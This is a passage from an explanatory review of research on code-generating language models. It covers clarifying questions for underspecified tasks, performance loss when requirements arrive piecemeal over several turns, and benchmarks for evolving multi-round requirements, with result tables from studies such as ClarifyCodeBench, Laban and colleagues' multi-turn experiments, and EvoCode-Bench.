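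These scores exceed what the models achieved on the original, unaltered tasks. But the programmers and the simulated user could see unit tests for each task when they answered, so their answers could include details missing from the original description, much as a test case in the prompt does. The programmers' answers also raised GPT-4's score from 51.5% to 60.2% on a version of MBPP with about 100 tests per task, so they conveyed more than a few sample cases.

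The system also depended on the three demonstrations in its prompts, which included examples of good questions. When Mu and colleagues removed them, GPT-4 averaged 68.6%, barely above the 68.0% it reached without the system. Demonstrations alone don't explain the gain, because a baseline with three demonstrations of step-by-step reasoning reached only 69.8%.

Asking about every task was less effective. GPT-Engineer, an open-source tool that did this, averaged 69.9% with GPT-4. When asked to sort a list, GPT-Engineer using ChatGPT asked five questions, including which programming language to use, although the prompt already contained Python code. ClarifyGPT asked only whether the order should be ascending or descending.

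### How much a question is worth

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, use information theory to choose between possible questions. They measure uncertainty about the intended program as entropy. If the possible readings of a request have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy after the answer.

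Suppose the two readings of the second-largest task are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. The answer to "Do equal numbers count once?" leaves only one reading, which reduces the entropy to 0, so the question is worth 1 bit. If the model always writes correct code for the reading it chooses, its expected pass rate rises from 50% to 100%. A question such as "Should the function return a number?" is worth 0 bits, because the answer is the same under both readings.

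Kobalczyk and colleagues treat all programs that fit the request as equally likely, because a model's preferences may not match the user's. The best yes-or-no question then splits the candidates in half. Eight candidates have an entropy of 3 bits, and a question that divides them four and four gains 1 bit of information. A question that separates one candidate from the other seven gains only 0.54 bits on average. Questions with more possible answers can gain more but take the user more effort to answer.

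For code, the researchers made each question an input for the requested function. The model proposed five inputs, and the harness ran a sample of candidate programs on each and selected the input that divided the programs most evenly. When the task is to find the second-largest number, [5, 5, 3] is a better question than [8, 2, 5], because every reasonable program returns 5 for [8, 2, 5]. The user then supplies the correct output for the selected input. In another version, the user only confirms or rejects a proposed test.

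On 47 APPS problems, GPT-4o mini's pass rate rose from about 35% to 75.1% after four model-written questions without this selection, and to 87.2% with it. On 48 HumanEval tasks, selection made little difference, with the rate rising from about 71% to 83.5% without it and 83.8% with it.

Clarification accounts for only part of these gains. The correct program answered questions in place of the user, and the harness discarded any new program that failed a test built from those answers. This removes buggy programs even when the request is clear. Some tasks are ambiguous, though. One HumanEval task is to count sentences that start with the word "I", but it doesn't specify whether "I'm" counts. The method also assumes that the request needs clarifying, and it doesn't include a way to decide when to stop asking.

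### Removing information and asking for it back

Most benchmarks for clarifying questions remove information from complete tasks. A model that gets some of that information back should do better than one that never had it, so a gain over the altered tasks is a weak result. It is more useful to compare the score after asking with the score on the full tasks. If a model solves 60% of the full tasks, 30% of the altered ones, and 45% of the altered ones after asking, its questions recovered half of the loss.

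*HumanEvalComm* (Wu and Fard, 2024) rewrote HumanEval's 164 tasks by hand into 762 flawed versions. One original task is to add 1 to every number in a list. The ambiguous version replaces 1 with "a number", the incomplete version stops mid-sentence and has no examples, and the inconsistent version has examples that add 2. The prompt let the model either write code or ask questions, and GPT-3.5 answered the questions in the user's place.

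The five models tested mostly wrote code instead of asking questions. ChatGPT asked a question in 14.2% of cases, and its pass@1 fell from 65.6% on the original tasks to 31.3% on the altered ones. The other models asked in 4.8% to 37.9% of cases. ChatGPT asked questions on 31.7% of the incomplete tasks but only 5.8% of the ambiguous ones, perhaps because an unfinished sentence is easier to notice than a second possible meaning.

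Wu and Fard then built an agent called Okanagan, which writes code, asks questions about the task and the code, and writes the code again. With ChatGPT as its model, the agent asked questions in 72.7% of cases and solved 39.6% of the altered tasks, recovering about 8 of the 34 points ChatGPT had lost. With DeepSeek Coder, it asked even more often but solved 38.1%, less than the 45.7% DeepSeek Coder solved by itself.

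The second comparison is unfair to the agent. Graduate students who checked samples of the conversations found that the simulated user supplied the missing information in reply to 38% of the DeepSeek Coder responses that contained no question, compared with under 1% for ChatGPT and none for Okanagan. DeepSeek Coder's score without the agent is therefore probably too high.

Okanagan also asked questions about clear tasks. It solved 27.5% of the original HumanEval, while ChatGPT solved 65.6%. Wu and Fard graded only the first response to these tasks, so every question counted as a failure. A real user could have replied that nothing was missing and then received the code. The 38-point gap measures how often the agent asked needlessly, and in practice those questions would mostly add extra turns.

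### Newer models on ClarifyCodeBench

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used harder problems and newer models. Two PhD students deleted information from 419 LiveCodeBench problems, leaving one to three gaps in each, and wrote a question and answer to fill each gap. In one example, "the square of A + B" could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. In each round, the model either asks one question or returns its code. If GPT-4o judges that the question matches one on the list, the model gets the answer. Otherwise, the model is told that the point isn't ambiguous.

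The table gives the average number of questions per task and the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Questions per task | Solved after asking | Solved with full requirement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 27.2 | 35.0 | −7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 29.8 | 43.8 | −14.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 39.1 | 50.0 | −10.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 27.7 | 47.5 | −19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 38.2 | 48.8 | −10.6 |
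| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 0.24 | 34.3 | 50.0 | −15.7 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 0.70 | 41.1 | 52.5 | −11.4 |

No model matched its score on the full requirement. The tasks contain 1.65 gaps on average, and most models asked far fewer questions than that. Gemini asked more than enough, but many of its questions missed the gaps. Reasoning slightly raised Claude's score on the full tasks but didn't make it ask more questions.

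Models that received every listed question and answer at the start still scored slightly lower than they did with the full requirement. Asking perfect questions would therefore have closed most of the difference.

Models had particular trouble with several gaps at once. The best model asked the right question 30% of the time on tasks with one gap, but no model asked both right questions more than 8% of the time on tasks with two. The kind of gap also mattered. Three models asked about every missing rule for numerical precision, but no model asked about more than 12.5% of the missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie. There were probably few precision gaps, since three models got identical results on them.

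Some of the lost points may come from deleting redundant sentences that would have prevented mistakes, rather than from ambiguity. One problem begins with a stack of 100 cards, and the students deleted a sentence guaranteeing that the stack always contains at least one card. The model then wrote a program that starts with an empty stack and crashes. The altered problem still states that there are 100 cards, so the model could have avoided the crash by reading more carefully, without asking a question.

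Fang and colleagues also score the questions. A right question in round i earns 1/log₂(i + 1) points, which is 1 in the first round and 0.63 in the second. They divide a model's total by the highest possible total for the number of rounds it used, counting at most as many rounds as the task has gaps. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 0.30 out of 1. The measure is lenient towards models that stop early, since a model that asks one right question about a task with three gaps and then writes code scores 1.

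*CONTRA* (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same benchmark, with at most five questions per task. Its method finds many possible questions, then removes the unnecessary ones. For every model, this produced better questions than ClarifyGPT or a prompt that leaves the questioning to the model, which often leads to necessary questions being missed.

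*ClarEval* (2026) alters tasks more drastically. It makes three versions each of 150 HumanEval tasks and 600 LiveCodeBench tasks, for a total of 2,250. One kind of version deletes the goal and keeps only the background. Unless a model guesses the goal or remembers the original task, it has to ask a question to solve the task, so these versions mainly test whether it notices that the goal is missing.

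### Underspecified repository issues

An agent in a code repository can find some missing information without asking, by reading the code, running it and reproducing an error. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested how much asking questions adds in this setting. They told GPT-4o to summarise the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and leave out the details an agent would need. On average, the summaries contained about 18% of the words in the originals.

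Six models worked on the issues under three conditions: with the full issue, with only the summary, or with the summary and a simulated user they could question. GPT-4o played the user and had the full issue, the developers' discussion of it and the names of the files to change. If the issue didn't contain an answer, GPT-4o replied that it didn't have the information. The models were told in the prompt that details were missing and that they should ask, so this experiment measured how well they asked questions and used the answers, but not whether they noticed that details were missing.

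Asking clarifying questions improved every model's score, by up to 74% in relative terms, but every model still did significantly worse than with the full issue. After asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue score, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These percentages don't measure how much of the loss the questions recovered. For example, a model that solves 60% of issues when given the full text, 40% when given only summaries and 48% when it can also ask questions reaches 80% of its full-issue score but recovers only 40% of the loss.

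Some models asked better questions than others. Llama asked vaguely about known workarounds, and the user had no information to give. Sonnet 4 asked which method fails on a certain kind of input, and learned the method's name. The Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per issue and Qwen3 Coder roughly six, but they obtained similar amounts of information.

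Models sometimes failed because they didn't use the answers they received. Even after learning which files to change, Qwen3 Coder often searched the code for them. It solved 52.4% of these issues and 55.4% of the others. Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of the issues for which it had obtained the file names and 37.9% of the rest. But it asked for the names in only 9% of cases, and those issues may have been easier.

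In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether models notice when information is missing. Each model received either a full issue or a summary and could choose whether to ask questions. A neutral prompt said to ask if anything was unclear, and a strongly worded one said that success depended on having all the relevant details. The table gives the percentage of summaries where the model failed to ask and the percentage of full issues where it asked needlessly.

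| Model | Failed to ask, neutral | Asked needlessly, neutral | Failed to ask, strong | Asked needlessly, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 8 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 | 0 | 10 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 | 0 | 66 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31 | 30 | 94 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 46 | 6 | 93 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Both Sonnet models became better at telling the two kinds of issue apart when the prompt encouraged questions. Sonnet 4 made the right choice in 74% of cases with the neutral prompt and 89% with the strong one. Sonnet 3.5 rose from 60% to 76%, and reached 84% with a third, more moderate prompt. Encouragement also made Sonnet 3.5 ask about more of the full issues. Llama asked about nearly every issue of either kind under the strong prompt, so it was right only about half the time. DeepSeek-V2 asked less under the stronger prompt, and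 Qwen3 Coder never asked. The experiment counted only questions in the first three turns.

Separating the decision to ask from the coding is one way to improve on this. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, built a multi-agent system that does this and tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified. The system resolved 69.4% of the 500 issues, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent, which narrowed the gap to agents that had the full instructions. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones, so it mostly avoided the needless questions that hurt Okanagan.

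Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that incomplete issues from real users usually contain more error messages, code and file references than these summaries, so an agent may need to ask less. Testing with the summaries therefore probably makes questions look more valuable than they would be for a typical issue. *SWE-Clar* (2026) avoids artificial summaries by using 100 paid commissions from the freelance site Upwork. The agent has to build each project from scratch and can question the client before it starts.

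### How often models ask, and whether training helps

In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiments, models almost never asked clarifying questions unless the prompt invited them to, even when the summary left out nearly everything. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested newer models that had a tool for asking the user questions. Each model ran 100 sessions on underspecified tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of work at a simulated software company. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

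When the models did ask, GPT-5.2 asked its first question after 43% of its steps on average, and Claude after 50%. Some of this delay is sensible, since exploring shows an agent what it can find for itself. But an agent that discovers a gap halfway through may already have built on a wrong guess. Agents can sometimes succeed despite a missing detail, so asking in every session isn't ideal either.

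One likely reason for the reluctance is that models trained to solve coding tasks alone get little practice in asking questions. Qwen3 Coder followed a fixed routine for SWE-bench-style issues so rigidly that Vijayvargiya and colleagues had to add a compulsory question phase to get it to ask anything in their main experiment. Kobalczyk and colleagues also suspect that training data contains few good clarifying questions, and suggest using their method to produce more.

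Other researchers have trained models to ask clarifying questions. Fang and colleagues describe earlier work that fine-tuned a model on deliberately incomplete tasks so that it would ask instead of guessing. Its developers report that the model asked better questions without losing coding ability. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which missing details affect whether an agent completes a software task, and bases the training rewards on that. This could discourage needless questions, because a question about an unimportant detail would earn little reward.

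## A requirement given in pieces

Even if the model doesn't ask clarifying questions, users volunteer missing details a few at a time, as they think of them or notice something wrong. By the last message, the model has the same information that one complete prompt would have given it.

A user might ask for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, then add that equal numbers count once, and then that the function should return nothing if there is no second number. A model that waits for all three messages can write the function in one pass. A model that starts coding after the first message may sort the list and return the second entry. After the second message it may add a loop that skips copies of the largest number, and after the third a check that the list has at least two entries. This program crashes on [5, 5], which has two entries but only one distinct number. Because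 the model patched its code after each message, the result is worse than a program written once from all three.

When a requirement arrives in pieces, the model also gets more attempts, because it can offer a program after every message. The extra attempts should raise its score, but building on guesses should lower it, and only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

### Cutting a task into pieces

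Laban and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this, with 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They took complete tasks from existing benchmarks, 90 to 120 for each of six kinds of work. The code tasks came from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. The others were database queries, calls to software tools, maths word problems, table captions and summaries. They prepared each task in four steps:

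1. A language model marked the separate pieces of information in the task. The researchers dropped any task with fewer than three.
2. The model rewrote each piece as a short conversational message. The first message stated the overall goal, and the others had to make sense in any order.
3. To check that nothing had gone missing, the researchers ran the original task ten times, a list of all the pieces ten times, and a shuffled list ten times. They kept a task only if both lists scored at least 80% as high as the original.
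4. Two of the researchers reviewed every remaining task by hand.

One HumanEval task is to detect whether an account balance ever drops below zero. The first piece is a request for a function called `below_zero` that does this. Later pieces specify the input (a list of transactions), the starting balance (0) and what to return. Two more contain one example each. Only 45 of HumanEval's 164 tasks yielded enough good pieces, so the code set leans towards the benchmark's more detailed tasks.

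GPT-4o mini then acted as a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. It had the whole task and the conversation so far, and in each turn it revealed at most one piece, the one that fitted best. If the model under test asked a question, the simulator could answer with the relevant piece. The model got no warning that the first message was incomplete. Whenever a reply contained a program, the harness ran the hidden tests on it, and the conversation ended when a program passed or no pieces were left.

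A conversation's score is the score of its best answer. A task given in six pieces therefore allows up to six attempts, compared with one for the single prompt, and a lucky guess after the first message counts in full. As with pass@k, more attempts give an advantage, so any drop in the piecemeal condition occurs despite it.

### Five ways to deliver the same information

Giving a requirement in pieces changes the wording, the number of messages, and whether the conversation contains earlier answers. Laban and colleagues used four other settings to separate the effects of these changes. The table gives two models' average scores on the code, database, tool and maths tasks.

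| Setting | What the model receives | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original task in one prompt | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| Concatenated | All the pieces as a list in one prompt | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Piecemeal | One new piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Recap | Piecemeal, then a last message repeating every piece | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Repeated reminders | One new piece per turn, plus all earlier pieces again | 65.3 | 61.8 |

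The concatenated prompt contains the same rewritten pieces as the conversation, so it shows the effect of rewriting alone. Rewriting lowered these two models' scores by about 2 points, so information lost in rewriting can't explain the fall of more than 30 points in the conversation.

Repeating all the earlier pieces of the requirement in each new message tests whether the model is simply forgetting them. The reminders recovered 6 of the 34 points that GPT-4o had lost and 11 of the 36 that GPT-4o mini had lost, so forgetting explains at most part of the loss.

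The recap is the most informative control. Its last message says that the model's earlier answers were wrong and repeats the list from the concatenated prompt. The model has also had several extra attempts by then, so if the earlier conversation did no harm, it should score at least as well with the recap as with the concatenated prompt. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the recap. The most likely cause is the conversation itself, including the model's own wrong answers, which fits the anchoring that Verma measured when models could see their failed programs. Recaps are also hard to use in practice because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last.

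These results support a workaround for a conversation that has gone wrong. The user can ask the model to summarise every request so far and paste the summary into a new conversation, so that the model receives the requests together, as in the concatenated setting.

### Best case and spread

Like pass@1, an average score doesn't show how successes are spread across tasks. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times per setting and calculated two further measures from the ten scores:

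aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose a model gets ten tasks as full prompts and always solves nine but never the tenth. Its average and aptitude are both 90, and its unreliability is 0. When the tasks are given in pieces, its average falls to 60. If it now always solves six tasks and never the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is still 0. If it instead solves each of the original nine in six or seven runs out of ten, its aptitude stays at 90 and its unreliability rises to 90.

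The results were much closer to the second case. Performance dropped by 39% on average, but aptitude fell by only about 15%, while unreliability rose by 112%. When the requirement was given in pieces, the best and worst runs of the same task differed by about 50 points on average.

With pass-or-fail scores, though, aptitude can stay the same even when a model solves a task far less often. A task has an aptitude of 100 whether the model solves it in all ten runs or in only two. The small fall in aptitude shows only that models could still sometimes solve most of the tasks.

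Lowering the sampling temperature didn't fix the problem. At temperature 0, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 with full prompts but about 30 in conversations, even when the simulated user was also at temperature 0. Models aren't fully deterministic at that setting, and one different word in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

Going from one piece to two raised unreliability more than going from two to eight. The researchers merged the pieces of 31 tasks to make versions with one to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with one piece, 49 with two and 71 with eight. GPT-4o mini's was 32, 45 and 56. The researchers conclude that the size of the pieces makes little difference, but GPT-4o kept getting less reliable as the pieces became smaller.

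### What happened to code

The six-task averages include summaries and table captions, which a similarity measure or another model graded. Code was graded by hidden tests, and the drop was smaller. For six of the 15 models, the table gives the average percentage of code tasks solved.

| Model | Full | Concatenated | Piecemeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
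| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| o3 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0 | 76.2 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0 | 52.7 | 51.6 |
| Average of all 15 models | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |

On average, the models lost about 21 points, or 30% of their full-prompt score. Rewriting the task accounts for 6.5 of those points and piecemeal delivery for the other 15. The split varies a lot between models. Llama 3.3 70B lost 19 points to the rewriting and only 1 more to piecemeal delivery, while o3 lost none to the rewriting and 34 to piecemeal delivery. Comparing only the full-prompt and piecemeal scores would therefore greatly overstate how much piecemeal delivery hurt Llama.

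Part of the loss from rewriting the prompts may come from the missing function signature. The full HumanEval prompts include it, while the pieces describe the function in words. Khojah and colleagues found that the signature mattered more than any other addition to a prompt.

Extra reasoning did not protect the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, when the requirement was given in pieces. Laban and colleagues note that these models' replies were 33% longer on average than those of the other models, which may have made the problem worse.

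### Why models lose their way

The researchers searched their logs for causes and propose four. The first is that models answer too early. On code and maths tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. A model that answers early has to guess the missing details, and its guesses then conflict with later messages. Some of the difference in scores may be an artefact, because a correct answer ends the conversation, so a first answer that is correct always falls in the last turn.

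The second cause is that models relied on their earlier answers. They tended to extend their previous program instead of discarding its wrong assumptions, so programs grew with each attempt. Even correct programs were 27% longer when the requirement came in pieces than when it came in one full prompt (850 characters against 668).

Third, models gave the most weight to the first and last turns. The researchers could measure this in the summary task by counting which documents a model cited. In summaries written at turn 8, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn, 13% to documents from turn 1 and only 8% to documents from turn 2. It's plausible that models also give less weight to a requirement stated halfway through a coding conversation, but this analysis can't show it.

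The fourth is long replies. The researchers sorted the ten runs of each task by the length of the model's messages. On code, the fifth with the shortest messages scored 55.3 and the fifth with the longest scored 42.5. Longer replies probably contain more assumptions, though a model may also write more when it is already struggling.

Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt that the user might not provide everything at once, and that it could ask for clarification, helped more with code than with other tasks. Its score on code requirements given in pieces rose from 61.3 to 68.0, but its average over four kinds of task rose by only 1 point because its score on tool calls fell.

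The effect also depends on the task. Laban and colleagues had two models translate documents that arrived two sentences at a time, and the scores didn't fall. The earlier translation stays intact when new sentences arrive, but a new requirement can change a whole program.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop in multi-turn performance to a breakdown in communication between user and model rather than a lack of capability. They added a "Mediator" that uses past conversations to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions, and the drop shrank significantly for a range of models.

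Training can also shrink the gap. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), researchers trained models to hold back in the middle turns and to answer at the end as they would answer a complete prompt, using only the models' own single-prompt answers as a guide. They conclude that this largely closes the gap, although the test sets have only about 100 tasks of each kind. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026), Luo, Liu and colleagues trained models on maths problems to keep a short running memory in place of the growing conversation. These models did better than models that used the full history, even when the memory-trained models were also given the full history in the test. The tests covered maths and question answering, not code. Like the recap experiment, both results suggest that the models can do the tasks but the earlier conversation gets in the way.

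### The rerun on newer models

In February 2026, Laban and his team repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%. The largest improvement was on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10 to 20%.

The two averages may not have the same baseline. The original 39% is a drop from the full prompt, while The Decoder describes the rerun as a comparison with the concatenated prompt. On code, the original 15 models lost 30% against the full prompt but 23% against the concatenated one. If the rerun used the concatenated prompt as its baseline, its loss of 10 to 20% is a smaller improvement than it seems.

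In a later study, *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They found that 44% had expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained. They classed the difficulty with multi-turn instructions as weakened but still holding.

### Agents and demanding users

The code tasks in these experiments are single functions, while agents work in whole repositories. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 complex tasks, 25 from each of three benchmarks. Each agent received a task either complete in one prompt or from a simulated user who started with a brief overview, reviewed the agent's plan and code, and added requirements one at a time. Both conditions used the same tests and grading criteria. Only the agent's final version counted, whereas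 Laban and colleagues gave credit for early lucky guesses.

In one conversation, the user asked for a way to carry several independent data streams over one network connection. After seeing the plan, the user specified what the function that opens a session must return. In later messages, the user corrected the configuration settings, the names of six counters and the method for opening a stream. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The second column is an average over two simulated users.

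| Model | Complete prompt | Through the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3 | 17.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3 | 18.7 |

The two strongest models, both since superseded, lost about half their score, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Sonnet's loss of less than 3 points could easily be due to chance. For the four models with a known price, the conversations also cost 2.1 to 3.5 times as much per task.

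Most agents learned what the user wanted. A grading model judged that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 eventually addressed more than 90% of the goals on average, but their code often failed the tests. GPT-5.5 labelled the causes of 287 failures, with more than one label allowed. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, and misunderstandings about 14%. Forgotten requirements would be expected, given the findings on middle turns. Bugs also occur with complete prompts, so without a similar count for those runs, it isn't clear how many bugs the conversation caused.

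Slow delivery may explain less of the drop than the comparison suggests. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a neutral user who passed on requirements when the agent asked. In the example they print, this user sends the whole specification in the first message. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3% of the tasks with the neutral user, and 25.3% and 22.7% with the demanding one. These gaps of three and five tasks could be chance. Even with the neutral user, both models scored about 20 points lower than with the complete prompt, so most of the drop seems to come from getting the task through a user at all. The simulated user may have left out details that the tests check, or the agents may have submitted too early. Pasting the user's messages into a single prompt, as in the concatenated setting, would help distinguish these explanations.

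*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) converts all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified into conversations. The agent starts with a vague request based on the issue's title. A simulated user has the full issue text, but neither the solution nor the tests, and replies when the agent writes to it. King and Flanigan ran four models, each with three sets of instructions: the standard ones for an agent called OpenHands, a version that Vijayvargiya and colleagues designed to make the agent ask questions, and a new version that tells the agent to list the details it needs, mark the missing ones as unknown and fill them in by asking.

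| Model | Standard agent | Agent told to ask | Agent with a list of unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.5 | 54.6 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34.3 | 54.2 | 58.8 |
| Devstral 2 Small | 26.8 | 42.2 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 23.2 | 25.4 | 32.3 |

With the standard agent, GPT-5 was 13 points ahead of GPT-5 mini. Once the instructions encouraged questions, the two were level, although GPT-5 is the stronger coder and cost more than three times as much per task. King and Flanigan found that GPT-5 did best on the harder problems but worse on simple ones, partly because it asked too much. In one quick fix, it sent a long list of questions and the user answered two. GPT-5 never followed up on how to treat improper inputs, and its program ignored them instead of raising an error. On the same task, GPT-5 mini asked two useful questions.

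This experiment measures how much piecemeal delivery lowers scores less directly than the previous one did. The project's website, *Dialogue SWE-Bench*, compares the results with SWE-bench Verified scores that others had reported, mostly for the same agent software, so the conditions may differ in other ways. King and Flanigan also tested whether the conversation mattered by replacing every user reply on 50 tasks with a message that the user was unavailable. GPT-5 mini fell from 68% to 40% and GPT-5 from 58% to 44%. To solve 44% of the tasks from one vague sentence, GPT-5 must have gotten the missing details from the repository or from its memory of these public projects.

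### The simulated user as an instrument

All these scores depend on a language model that plays the user, and that model's mistakes can look like failures of the model under test. Laban and colleagues read a sample of their conversations and judged 96% of the coding ones valid. The simulated user revealed exactly one piece of the requirement in about 95% of its coding messages, and the program that extracted the answers worked 93% of the time. These error rates are too low to produce a 15-point drop.

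King and Flanigan checked 120 conversations for three faults in the simulated user: contradicting the issue, straying from the goal, and claiming to do something impossible, such as running code. They found none in 97.5% of the conversations. When the simulator didn't check and correct its own drafts, the figure was 82.5%. About 12% of the labels given to SWE-INTERACT failures were for a requirement that the simulated user had never stated, so some agents failed because they lacked information that a complete prompt would have given them.

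Changing the simulator can change which model scores highest. With Opus 4.7 as the simulated user, GPT-5.5 solved 25.3% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 22.7%. With GPT-5.5 as the user, Opus 4.8 led by 30.7% to 24.0%. GPT-5.5 was the more thorough simulator, sending Opus 4.8 about 12 messages per task instead of 7 and inspecting the agent's files more than four times as often. Each lead was only a few tasks, so chance may explain some of the reversal, but a ranking from a single simulator deserves little trust when the scores are this close.

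A simulated user may follow its instructions perfectly and still not resemble a person. Raghavendra and colleagues cite several studies that found simulated users too cooperative and too alike in style, which inflates agents' scores. Laban and colleagues expect their results to understate the problem for a similar reason. Their simulated user never gives up, has always supplied everything by the end, and never changes the goal, though goals often change in real projects.

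Real users may also be easier for a model to work with in some respects. Laban and colleagues' simulator only rarely told the model that an answer was wrong, while a developer who runs a faulty program will usually say so. King and Flanigan cite a study of real coding sessions in which users corrected or rejected the agent's output 44% of the time. People also don't split their requests into such small pieces. In an experiment that Laban and colleagues cite, participants who were given a complete task to relay in a chat relayed all of it 34% of the time. The piecemeal setting is therefore better as a stress test than as an estimate of how much performance users lose.

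Recent benchmarks build their simulated users from real conversations. The demanding user in SWE-INTERACT imitates the most common type of user in a collection of recorded coding sessions, an expert who writes short messages and objects to details. *SWE-Together* (2026), by researchers at Meta, rebuilds 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions, with a simulator that keeps the original user's intentions and intervenes when the agent's progress calls for it. Stronger agents generally solved more tasks and needed fewer corrections, so coding skill and skill with users were more closely linked than in King and Flanigan's results. *SWE-Journey* (2026) uses four types of user drawn from real interactions, and longer tasks that require more turns.

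## Requirements that grow and change

Many requirements change after the first version of a program works. Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, counting duplicates once. When the function works, the user asks for an option to return the third- or fourth-largest number too. Later, the user decides that duplicates should count separately. For [5, 5, 3], this changes the correct second-largest number from 3 to 5.

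An evaluator therefore can't use one fixed set of hidden tests, because a later request can make an earlier test wrong. The model also has to build on its own earlier code, so a poor design choice at the start can cause a failure much later. Papers on this condition often call a turn a round.

### One codebase over many rounds

In *EvoCode-Bench*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 13 agents on 26 tasks with 5 to 15 rounds each, 227 rounds in total. The agent keeps the same session and workspace (its folder of files) throughout a task. After each round, hidden tests check the new requirement and every earlier one that still applies. The tests check only the program's behaviour, since agents may organise the same tool differently.

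One 15-round task is to build a command-line tool that processes data files and always produces identical output. In round 5, the user asks for a different kind of checksum, a short code that shows whether a file has changed. The user then asks to rename the field that stores the checksums in round 10, correct a default setting in round 12, and change how the tool computes a different set of codes in round 15. An agent that handles only the latest request fails if the old field is still there or if its edit undoes an earlier correction.

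The multi-round score, MT@4, gives an agent four attempts at each task. An attempt ends at its first failed round, and all later rounds count as zero. For each task,

credit = rounds passed by the attempt that got furthest / rounds in the task

and MT@4 is the average credit over the 26 tasks. For the single-round score, SR, the harness sets up the workspace with the reference solution to all earlier rounds, and the agent gets one attempt at the next round. SR is the share of the 227 rounds that it passes.

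| Model | Single-round (SR) | Multi-round (MT@4) | Tasks finished, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 44.0 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7 | 54.0 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4 | 52.4 | 10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9 | 36.2 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.0 | 31.9 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7 | 13.7 | 3 |

These models have since been superseded. Opus 4.6 has the highest single-round score but ranks third on the multi-round score. It leads Opus 4.7 by five of 227 single rounds, and its 10-point multi-round deficit equals fewer than three tasks, so the change in order could be chance.

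The drop from SR to MT@4 is much larger, 22 to 35 points for these six models. Averaged over all 13 agents, the multi-round pass rate falls from 46.7% in round 1 to 21.3% in round 5. Shen and colleagues attribute much of this to the state of the agents' own workspaces.

### The arithmetic of stopping at the first failure

Stopping at the first failure lowers a score even if an agent's earlier code does no harm. Suppose an agent passes every round with probability p = 0.767, the single-round score of Opus 4.7, whoever wrote the code it starts from. It gets through two rounds with probability 0.767², or 0.59, and through eight with probability 0.12. On an eight-round task,

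expected credit = (p + p² + … + p⁸) / 8 ≈ 0.36

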